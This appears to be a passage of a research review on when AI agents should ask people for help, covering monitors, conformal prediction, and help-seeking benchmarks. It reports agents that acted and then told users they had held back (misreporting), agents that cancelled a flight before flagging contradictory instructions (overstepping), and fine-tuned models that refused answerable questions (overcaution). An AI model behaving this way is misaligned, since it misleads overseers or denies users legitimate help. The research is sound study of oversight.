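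*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards, in worlds where their actions have permanent effects. The number of questions grows at most in proportion to *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions of the input. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would take up to about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. The rate of asking goes to zero, but it would fall extremely slowly for inputs as complex as a customer's message.

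### When identical inputs need different answers

The refund agent's situation violates the assumptions behind these results. A genuine customer and one already refunded can send the same text. The distance between the two inputs is then zero, so local generalization requires the clerk's action for one to be exactly as safe for the other, whatever the value of *L*. But paying is right for the first customer and wrong for the second. This case can't arise in Plaut and colleagues' model, because the mentor's action there depends only on the input that the agent sees, while the clerk's depends on the ledger. The 2025 paper lists total observability among its limiting assumptions.

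If the company ran the algorithm anyway, the agent would ask about the first few common requests and see the clerk pay some customers and refuse others. From then on, both actions would have an approved example at distance zero, so no common request would look unfamiliar. The agent would stop asking, apart from the occasional random question.

Kosoy's rule fails in the same way if the agent treats the text as the full state. Once the clerk has paid in one case and refused in another with the same text, every remaining hypothesis allows both actions, so the agent considers both safe and stops delegating.

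Cohen and Hutter's agent can use its whole history, and its mentor can act at random, but the probabilities of the mentor's actions must depend only on that history. The clerk violates this condition too. The clerk pays only genuine customers, so every payment the clerk makes turns out well. An agent that learns from these records without distinguishing the clerk's decisions to pay from its own will wrongly conclude that paying is safe.

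The positive theorem still doesn't apply when each real request has its own order number. The order numbers that already have a refund follow no pattern that an agent could learn, so each order is like a separate section in the negative theorem's proof, and the agent learns nothing about the next order from an answer about this one.

Suppose one double payment in 100 did irreparable harm, for instance because the company's payment provider closed its account. Each common request that the agent pays without asking would then carry a 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.2% risk of such harm. After 1,000 such payments, the chance that no irreparable harm has occurred is about 13%. To keep the total risk below 5%, the agent can pay at most 25 customers without asking, whether it handles 1,000 requests or a million. The share of requests that need a question therefore rises toward 100% as the work continues, whereas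 under the positive theorem it falls to zero. The agent could also avoid the harm by refusing everyone, but that costs 32 per request, compared with 8 for asking.

Soft aliasing is less severe. If two inputs are 0.01 apart and responding to one with the action suited to the other lowers the chance of safety by 0.5, the assumption still holds with *L* at 50. The guarantee still applies but is much weaker, because the limit on regret grows in proportion to *L*. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 millimeters. They reply that a better encoding would place a 3-millimeter and a 3.1-millimeter spot far apart, but that is possible only if the input contains the difference.

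When the fact that determines the right action is in the agent's history, the theorems can apply again, with the history as the input. The robot that has to remember where it picked up the phone could learn from a mentor and eventually stop asking, but it would need to ask more questions first because a longer input has more dimensions.

How long the refund agent must keep asking depends on how often the hidden fact changes. If it didn't know whether the company refunds opened items, one answer would serve for every later customer. A ledger entry, however, concerns a single purchase. The clerk's answer stays in the history and covers the rest of that conversation, but the agent has to ask again for the next customer, even when the request is a common one. It should stop asking only if the burden of asking outweighs the benefit of the answer, or if the company lets it see the ledger.

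## Monitors that route cases to a person

A company can have a *monitor*, rather than the agent itself, decide which cases go to a person. The monitor is a component separate from the agent's policy, and it bases its decisions on the policy's inputs, outputs or internal state. Because the policy stays the same, the company can refer more cases on a quiet day and fewer on a busy one without changing how the agent handles the rest.

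For each refund request, the monitor computes a *signal*, a number that should be higher when the agent is more likely to be wrong. If the signal exceeds a *threshold*, the monitor holds the payment and passes the case to the clerk. The clerk checks the ledger and replies. The reply is added to the agent's history, and the agent then pays or refuses the refund. A fault at any stage can spoil the result. For example, an accurate signal does little good if the threshold is so low that every request goes to the clerk, or if the warning comes after the payment.

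### What a monitor can learn without the ledger

A monitor that receives the same message and order record as the agent cannot tell which customers a shop has already paid either. But it can learn that the agent often decides requests of this kind wrongly.

A monitor can estimate the risk of the common request more easily than it can identify which situation applies to a particular customer. The estimate requires only one number for all such requests, the 20% error rate that an audit of past payments would show. Identifying the situation would require a separate fact about each customer, which the text does not contain.

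Such a monitor can do well on standard tests without any information about the ledger. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 requests are of the common, ambiguous kind, and that the agent gets 20 of those wrong and decides the other 900 requests correctly. The monitor gives the 100 ambiguous requests the same high score and everything else a low one. If one wrong decision and one right decision are picked at random, the monitor scores the wrong one higher 92% of the time and ties them otherwise. Counting ties as half gives it a test score of 96%, although it cannot separate wrong decisions from right ones within the ambiguous group. Sending all 100 to the clerk is still worthwhile, because the expected loss on each is 20 if the agent decides alone, and the fee for asking is 8.

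*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies this idea to agents with aliased states. An oracle demonstrates the right actions or corrects the agent's, and a separate model learns from this feedback where the agent is likely to err. The agent can use that model to decide when to consult the oracle. The model predicted errors better than the baselines in two test domains.

The paper treats feedback as noisy and errors as rare, and both are true of refunds. Identical requests are marked "error" 20% of the time and "fine" 80% of the time, so a monitor that classified each kind of request by majority vote would label this kind "fine". Only 20 decisions in 1,000 are wrong, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 98% of the time.

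Sometimes a monitor can't learn even the error rate. If nobody checked payments against the ledger, the double payments wouldn't be recorded as errors in its training data, and the common request would look safe. If every request looked like the common kind, the monitor could only refer all of them or none. The monitor's estimate, like the agent's own, also goes out of date when the mix of customers changes.

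### Choosing a signal

Some of the signals that monitors use would catch the common refund request, which is familiar but ambiguous. Others would catch the first orders with the new "R7" code, which are clear but unfamiliar.

| Signal | Catches the common request? | Catches the first "R7" orders? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own confidence | Only if the agent has learned the 20% share | Unreliably |
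| Disagreement among several models | No, if all have learned the same odds | Only if the models respond differently to the code |
| Distance from the training data | No | Yes, if it registers so small a change |
| Failure predicted from past outcomes | Yes | Not until some have gone wrong |
| An extra sensor, such as access to the ledger | Yes, and it singles out the customers already paid | Only if it carries the relevant fact |

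A model's confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, but ambiguity can inflate it. Goloburda and colleagues tested models on vague questions and found that, for some models, stated confidence was less misleading than word probabilities or agreement among repeated answers.

A monitor can also estimate ambiguity separately. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), adding a classifier for ambiguous questions improved error prediction on both clear and ambiguous questions. The classifier identified ambiguity best on a hand-labelled dataset, which suggests that a company's clerks could help by marking the requests they cannot decide without the ledger.

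Measuring disagreement between models takes more computation. As *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) points out, the standard method requires training several models and running each one on every input. It can also raise alarms over harmless differences, such as when the models choose different but good ways for a robot to grasp a cup.

Developers could instead train the policy to report its own risk of failure. *CalVLA* (2026) trained a robot policy to do this, using the outcomes of its tasks. The policy's confidence then separated failures from successes better than several methods that left the policy unchanged, but not clearly better than a simple linear formula applied to the unchanged policy's internal state. The training also lowered the policy's average success at the tasks. Training a separate monitor avoids this risk because it doesn't change the policy.

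A monitor can send fewer cases to a person when it has information the agent lacks. Suppose privacy rules bar the agent from reading the ledger but allow a program in the accounts department to read it and flag requests. Of 100 ambiguous requests, the program would send the clerk only the 20 from customers already paid. If the rules also let the agent receive the flag, the agent would hardly need the clerk.

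### Conformal prediction and robots that ask

*Conformal prediction* is a way to set the threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

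A language model first writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and its probability for each letter becomes that option's score. To calibrate the system, the researchers collect *N* scenarios with known right answers and record for each

*κ* = 1 − the probability the model gave to the right option

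For an error limit of ε, they sort these numbers and let *q* be the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In a new scenario, the *prediction set* contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If the set contains only one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person to choose.

Suppose there are 99 calibration scenarios and ε is 10%, so *q* is the 90th smallest value, say 0.7. The set then includes every option with a probability of at least 0.3. The robot asks if the model assigns 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.4 to the metal bowl, but acts if the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1.

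The guarantee comes from the ranking. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 99, its *κ* is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than *q* and the right option is in the set. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's quality, but a poor model produces larger sets and more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with GPT-3.5, the robot would have asked in 86% of kitchen scenarios instead of 67%.

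The researchers used 400 calibration scenarios, which took 1.5 hours to label for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on the lowest probability the model gave to a right option anywhere in the sequence, so the guarantee covers the whole task. They tested this on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which the model knew, with a target success rate of 75%. The comparison method adds options, from most to least probable, until their total probability passes a fixed level. The researchers set that level so that both methods had the same planning success.

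| | KnowNo | Comparison method | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plans | 76% | 76% | 41% |
| Tasks completed | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Steps at which the robot asked | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Runs with at least one question | 92% | 100% | 0% |

The robot still asked in nearly every run, because the person's tastes were not in its input and calibration cannot put them there.

The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text lists the objects accurately, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. In the kitchen test, the target was 85% and the plans were right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

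Whether the refund agent asks for help depends sharply on the error limit. Suppose its probabilities are accurate, at 0.8 for "pay" and 0.2 for "refuse" on each of the 100 ambiguous requests, and it is certain and right about the other 900. With a limit of 5%, *q* is 0.2, the set for each ambiguous request contains only "pay", and the agent never asks. It pays 20 customers in 1,000 twice, which is within the limit. With a limit of 1%, *q* rises to 0.8, both options enter the set, and the agent asks about all 100. The agent asks only if the company sets the limit below 2%. Conformal prediction in this form also does not account for a double payment costing more than a wrongful refusal.

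*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) relaxes earlier work's assumption that the robot can do whatever it plans. The policy proposes ten sequences of movements, and a learned simulator predicts the result of each. One model describes these results in words, and another picks the description that fits the instruction, with "none of the above" always among the choices. After calibration, the choice is a set of one or more options. If the set contains a single sequence, the robot acts. If it contains several options, the system treats the instruction as unclear and asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the system treats this as a missing skill, so a person takes the controls and the correction trains a small network added to the policy.

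One of Yuan and colleagues' instructions tells a robot to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side", but the robot doesn't know which hand is dominant. If all ten proposals use the right-hand hole, a model asked directly tends to approve them. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model first list the user's possible intentions with a probability for each, so that it considers that the user may be left-handed. When they instead asked the model to reason step by step, this led to questions in nearly every case.

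Three arrangements were compared by how much work they left to people, measured as the share of steps at which a person intervened, averaged over runs.

| Task | Calibrated system | Person watches and steps in | Alarm on model disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block into a hole | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Nut onto a peg (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The calibrated system needed the least intervention, but this measure counts a question as one step, however long the person takes to answer. The middle column also leaves out the effort of watching every run.

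### Asking too late in CoinRun

In KnowNo, the model's probabilities reflect the ambiguity at least roughly, but a policy that has learned the wrong goal may show no uncertainty when it needs help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with CoinRun, the game in which agents that always found the coin at the right-hand end learned to run there and ignore the coin.

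They trained one agent that way and a second, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 of the random levels and could request the mentor's action at any step. The researchers tried five measures of the agent's confidence, such as the probability of its most likely action, and set the thresholds for asking based on its confidence during training. They did not penalize requests for help, but compared methods at equal rates of asking.

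With each of the five measures, the agent collected more coins than it did playing alone, even when it rarely asked for help. No measure was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it reached the coin in the middle of a level, which was the only difference from training.

A detector of unusual inputs did little better when given the raw image, in which the coin takes up few pixels. It improved when given the agent's internal features, but its requests were still unrelated to the coin's appearance. Asking for help at random beat every confidence measure and did about as well as the detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because they were spread over the whole level, so some guidance came before the mistake.

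To see how much better a monitor could be, two were trained on the test levels themselves, with access to the mentor. Both outperformed every other method and the mentor playing alone. The monitor that received the image asked for help on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never otherwise. The one that received only the agent's internal features asked less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and mostly near ledges, where many of the coins lay.

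This suggests that the agent's features did not represent the coin. A monitor that reads only those features cannot distinguish levels with a coin nearby from levels without one, although the image shows the difference. The monitor still learned from outcomes that the agent's choices near ledges often went wrong, just as a refund monitor could learn that the common request is risky. The confidence signals were not trained on outcomes, so they could not pick up this pattern in the same way.

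The result extends beyond one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a set of tests in which a monitor decides at every step whether a novice or an expert acts, including when to return control to the novice. The monitor must be developed without access to the expert or the new conditions. The score subtracts a penalty for each step the expert takes and is averaged over several penalty sizes.

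The study compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks, and trained more than 2,600 monitors. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a rate chosen in advance, again beat more elaborate methods in several environments. In ten environments, monitors based on the agent's confidence did significantly better than the detector of unusual inputs.

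Danesh and colleagues chose thresholds without the expert by using the novice in its place and a less trained copy as the novice. To find the weak point, they also chose thresholds under the real test conditions, which made little difference in most environments. Letting a network learn the whole asking rule under those conditions brought large gains in ten of the 19 environments. Among networks trained this way, those that received the raw observation did better in 15 environments than those limited to the novice's internal features or action probabilities. Simple thresholds on a novice's confidence therefore miss much of the possible benefit. The experts were programs that always answered for a fixed penalty, so these tests provide little evidence about asking people, who tire and make mistakes.

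### False alarms

Suppose a refund monitor catches 90% of the ambiguous requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of 1,000 requests, 100 are ambiguous.

| | Sent to the clerk | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ambiguous requests | 90 | 10 |
| 900 clear requests | 45 | 855 |
| Total | 135 | 865 |

The clerk receives 135 requests, of which 45, or a third, are needless. If only 20 requests in 1,000 were ambiguous, the same monitor would send the clerk 18 of those and 49 clear ones, so almost three quarters would be needless.

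Even the 90 useful referrals seldom change the outcome. In about 72 of them the customer is genuine, and the clerk approves the payment that the agent would have made anyway. The clerk overrules the agent in only 18 of the 135 referrals, so the company should not judge the monitor by how often this happens. It also has to make sure that clerks keep opening the ledger even though they approve seven requests in eight.

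A monitor that checks every step is more likely to raise a false alarm during a longer task. If it has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each step, it will interrupt 64% of faultless 20-step tasks at least once.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) found this problem in a monitor that looked excellent in hindsight. OpenVLA is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Covering part of the simulated camera image with a black rectangle cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. Mahato and Ren then trained a simple classifier on the policy's internal activity to recognize the last steps before a failure. Given one such step and one earlier step from the failed runs, the classifier ranked them correctly 97% of the time. Another signal, how much the policy's actions varied when the image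 shifted slightly, did no better than chance.

The alarm threshold was set using runs with a clear camera image. On those same runs, the alarm went off an average of 3.32 times per run, although it was active for only 2.63% of the steps. Some of these alarms may have been correct, since the policy failed in 43 of 100 runs with a clear image. The classifier's 97% figure is probably too favorable, because its training and test runs started from the same arrangements of objects. The figure fell to 69% when the camera image shifted instead of being partly covered.

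A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for repeated warnings. The one in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) simulates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and checks whether they lead far from the training data or toward failure. It is trained to recognize danger from the moments just before people chose to step in, so the robot doesn't have to fail first. It raises a failure alarm only if at least five of the last ten states look dangerous. If 5% of states were falsely flagged, independently of one another, about one in 16,000 groups of ten states would trigger a false alarm. Real flags cluster because neighboring states are alike, so the reduction in false alarms is smaller. The rule also delays true warnings until the fifth flag.

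The robots improved between rounds as people corrected them. In the third round, a real robot packing coffee pods succeeded in 92.5% of runs with human help, compared with 57.5% for an earlier method that used disagreement among policies and an estimate of risk.

Different failures may also need different detectors. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) combined a fast check for erratic movement with a slower one for lack of progress. The fast check compares each plan with the one before it, since a robot that keeps revising its plan for the same few movements is probably failing. The slower check uses a vision-language model to watch the video so far and judge whether the robot is making progress, which took 14 seconds on average. Together they caught 18% more failures than either did alone.

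Agia and colleagues set the threshold for erratic movement by applying conformal prediction to successful runs. This guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on missed failures, and the guarantee holds only for runs that resemble the calibration runs. KnowNo's guarantee limits errors instead.

Help requests also depend on how people label the training data. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained small networks to use a robot policy's uncertainty to predict when the robot needed help. An expert either marked every step at which the robot needed help or recorded only whether the run succeeded.

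| Basis of the alarm | Steps flagged in successful runs | Steps flagged in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels for every step | 4.7% | 47.2% |
| Success or failure of the run | 0.8% | 10.5% |
| Conformal threshold on uncertainty | 3.1% | 11.8% |

Labeling every step gave the most sensitive alarm and the earliest warning in failed runs, but also the most false alarms. Labeling only whole runs takes much less work and gave the alarm that went off least often.

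Calibrated thresholds become unreliable when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with extra objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train and calibrate a failure monitor. On a real robot, the monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. A monitor that called every run a failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, so the improved monitor still scored lower than that for the first policy. But an alarm on every run would be useless for choosing which runs need a person.

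### What the person sends back

A correct alarm helps only if the person's answer can repair the mistake. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a single sentence can help a robot policy without changing the policy itself. A person watches a video of one failed run and writes a correction such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turns this into a short push in the given direction, which the system adds to the policy's own movements in later runs of the same task.

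The two policies' failures on unfamiliar instructions fell into four kinds. In about half, the policy misinterpreted the instruction, and in almost a quarter it took the wrong object. In 5% to 7%, it stopped after the first part of the task. A push could correct only the remaining 22% to 23%, in which the policy had the right target and plan but moved too far, too little or too weakly.

The results fit that division. In simulation, corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. After the researchers moved a real robot's base, corrections that took 40 to 80 seconds to write raised its success at picking up and placing a familiar object from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions. Two longer tasks, folding a shirt and stacking boxes, stayed at 0 out of 30. A vision-language model that watched the same simulated failures and wrote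 the same kind of correction recovered none.

The simulated figures assume perfect routing, because the researchers applied corrections only to runs that had already failed. When they applied one correction to all 50 runs of a microwave task, it fixed five of the nine failures but caused eight of the 41 successes to fail. For that correction to help, a monitor would have to identify the failing runs in advance. The researchers also didn't test retrying without a correction, so chance may account for some of the recoveries. They wrote the corrections themselves.

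A monitor that hands a case to a person should therefore also indicate what kind of help the agent needs. The refund clerk can supply the missing fact in one word, but an agent that had misunderstood the company's refund rules would need an explanation, and might need training.

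## Training language-model agents to ask

A policy update can teach the refund agent to ask the clerk what is in the ledger, though it cannot teach the agent the ledger's contents. The lower bound of 20 applies only to an agent that must pay or refuse. If the agent can also ask, the best policy costs 8, the smallest of 20, 32 and 8. The agent still treats both kinds of customer alike, but asking is a sound first step with either, and the clerk's reply adds the missing fact to the agent's history.

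Suppose the agent asks about a share *q* of the common requests and pays the rest. Its average cost is

8*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 − 12*q*

Training can move *q* from 0 to 1 because the rule to be learned, "ask the clerk about requests like this", depends on the kind of request, which the agent can see. The agent must also learn not to ask about other requests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are of the common kind and the agent decides the other 900 correctly on its own. Asking about only the 100 costs 800 in total, and never asking costs 2,000. Asking about all 1,000 costs 8,000, so an agent that learns to ask about every request costs four times as much as one that never asks.

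### How well agents choose when to ask

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 tasks that strong models could usually solve, half of them software fixes and half database queries. They removed, blurred or contradicted three to five facts in each. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", without a definition of "quick". The agent can ask questions of a simulated colleague, played by a language model that has a list of the gaps. If a question targets one of the gaps, the model supplies the missing fact. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

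An agent notices many gaps only after it has started work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that target a gap) and recall (the share of gaps the agent asks about).

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

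This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two figures. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall and 8% precision. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, whereas the ordinary average would be 44%.

However, Ask-F1 doesn't account for costs. A refund agent that asked about all 1,000 requests would score 18% and one that never asked would score zero, even though the first would cost the company four times as much.

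The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, must ask | Software, all facts given | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The models failed in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex's questions covered only 14% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions covered 59%, but almost two thirds of them didn't address a gap.

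An agent must close every gap to pass, so the drop in pass rate overstates how often it misses individual gaps. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in 14% of attempts and would have a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks.

Developers have since replaced these models, and scores have risen fast. In early December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%. These appear to be pass rates across both domains, because the entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex match the paper's. When the best agents have to ask for missing facts, they now solve about as many of these tasks as the earlier models did when given every fact. Part of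 the rise may come from changes in how Scale Labs runs the test, since Claude Opus 4.6 has 38% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper. It is also unclear from the scores whether developers trained these models to ask or the improvement came with general ability.

Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an agent stops when it should do the work. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one version and refuse or ask on the other, which differs by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

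The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models succeeded in 81% of the tasks that called for action and 59% of those that called for restraint. They were no more careful when acting would change something, such as a booking or a bank balance, than when the task was only to report information.

Some agents stopped too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent acted and then told the user it had held back. When the agent had to discover the problem while working, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the information that revealed it. A policy update can in principle correct those failures, because the agent's history contained the information it needed.

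It also matters what information is missing. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 tasks so that the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or absent. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how the agents would have done with answers, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's success rate on the complete version of the task.

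| What the instructions lack | Success without answers | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last row is the closest to the refund case, because an instruction that omits a rule looks complete. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, about as many as with full instructions, and broke the unstated rule every time. The small estimated gain implies that they asked a question in only about 4% of the runs. An agent can hardly be blamed for breaking a rule that nobody mentioned. The refund agent is in the same position until someone tells it that shops sometimes pay refunds it cannot see, or trains it to expect this.

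How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. In one harness, NullClaw, agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A company whose agent asks too rarely may therefore be able to fix the problem by changing the harness instead of retraining the agent.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, deleted one or two pieces of information from existing tasks and ran agents on the results to find out which deletions mattered. They kept 285 variants, including some that agents always fail without the missing information and some in which agents can reliably infer it. A simulated user who has the original instructions answers the agents' questions about the deleted parts.

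On tasks that involve many software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 100% of the original tasks, but only 47% of the variants without asking and 78% when it could ask. Models differed widely in how often they asked. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and its pass rate did not rise, but it had already passed 79% without asking.

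Pu and colleagues changed this behavior by adding only a sentence to Claude Sonnet 4.5's prompt, saying either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was very busy.

| What the agent was told | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in average task score |
|---|---|---|
| The user is waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| The user is available but working | 241 | 23.8 points |
| The user is busy and should not be disturbed | 124 | 16.7 points |

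The agent asked 142 more questions with the waiting user than with the busy one and scored 8.9 points higher, so each extra question gained about half as much on average as each of the first 124. The agent had kept many of its more valuable questions when told to ask less. This suggests that a company could state in the prompt how busy the clerks are instead of retraining the agent whenever they get busier.

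Deployed agents also ask more questions on harder tasks. Anthropic trains Claude Code, its coding agent, to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about 500,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the agent asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software vendor, Claude Code asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted it in 7.1%.

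Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Another 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 12% were to obtain credentials or access. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The data covers late 2025 and early 2026, and a Claude model classified the stops.

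### Rewarding useful questions

To find out whether training improves this judgment, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the open model Qwen3 32B. Ask-F1 gives only one number at the end of a long task, so they replaced it with a reward that responds to each question:

reward = 0.3 × useful questions − 0.1 × useless questions + gaps found ÷ gaps in the task

A question counts as useless if it is irrelevant or repeats one the colleague has already answered. In a task with four gaps, an agent that finds three with five questions earns 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45, while an agent that asks nothing earns zero. The reward does not depend on whether the finished work is correct.

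One copy of the model was trained on database tasks and another on software tasks, with 120 training tasks and 30 test tasks in each domain. Both copies improved in recall, precision and pass rate on new tasks from their own domain. Each also improved in the other domain, though by less. The paper shows the gains in a chart but doesn't state their size. With 30 test tasks, one extra success raises the pass rate by 3.3 percentage points.

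The rise in precision is the best evidence that the model became more selective. If it had only become more willing to ask, its precision would probably have fallen. The pass rate matters too, because the model had to use the answers to finish work that the reward didn't measure.

Trinh and colleagues conclude from the transfer between domains that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, rather than learning habits specific to databases or software. The experiment does not establish this, because both domains had the same simulated colleague and at least three gaps in every task. A model that had learned to always expect missing facts in this setting would also have improved in both. Testing the trained model on tasks with no missing information, with the colleague still available, would help separate the two explanations.

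The reward also determines how sure an agent should be before it asks. Suppose the refund agent were trained on the same reward, with the ledger entry as the only possible gap. A useful question would earn 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 and a useless one would lose 0.1, so asking would raise its expected reward whenever the chance that the question was useful exceeded 0.1 ÷ 1.4, or about 7%. By the company's own costs, a useful question about a common request saves 20 − 8 = 12 and a needless one wastes 8, so the agent should ask only if that chance exceeds 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. Rewards of +12 and −8 would train the agent to use the 40% threshold.

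Other researchers reward the effect of the reply, which avoids having to list the gaps. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a separate model that stays fixed during training estimates the probability of the right answer before and after the reply. The reward for the question is

log (probability after the reply ÷ probability before the question)

Suppose this fixed model initially gives "pay" a probability of 80% and "refuse" 20%, and the clerk's reply shows which is right. Using natural logarithms, the reward for the question is log(1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.22 if the customer is genuine and log(1 ÷ 0.2) = 1.61 if a shop has already paid, for an average of 0.50. If the reply would be the same in both cases, the average reward is zero. The reward measures information rather than money, so a question can be rewarded even if the reply isn't worth the clerk's time. The method has a separate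 reward term for whether the agent asks at all.

*Clarify or Answer* (2026), on ambiguous questions about images, instead scores the wording of the agent's question. A question gains half a point if it ends with a question mark and has fewer than 50 words, and loses half a point otherwise. It also earns reward for targeting the missing context, differing from the user's question and resembling questions that people wrote. This can teach a model to ask clearly, but a clear question is of little use if the person being asked doesn't know the answer.

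### Fine-tuning models to decline

Training a model to admit that it lacks an answer has had a less favorable result. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses 1,000 questions about Minecraft, a video game whose makers keep adding features. For each question, a search program gave the model five passages from the game's wiki as it stood at the end of March 2025. That version answers 700 of the questions. The other 300 concern later additions, such as copper horse armor, and the model should say that it lacks the information. Denying that copper horse armor exists doesn't count as a correct response, because the model can't know whether it exists.

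Among the 27 models in the main test, Gemma 4 31B correctly declined 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues also tested three smaller models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. The clearest example was Trust-Align 3B, which correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was built from, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. In total, it declined about 268 unanswerable questions and 395 that the wiki could answer. The search had failed to find the relevant passage for 9% of the answerable questions, so missing passages could justify at most about 63 of those 395 refusals.

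The other two fine-tuned models also declined more and attempted less, including Abstain-R1, which had still performed strongly on answerable questions in its developers' own tests. All three ended up on or near the best combinations of the two rates that other models had already reached, but none surpassed them. In risk-coverage terms, fine-tuning had mostly moved the models to lower coverage without making them much better at telling which questions to decline.

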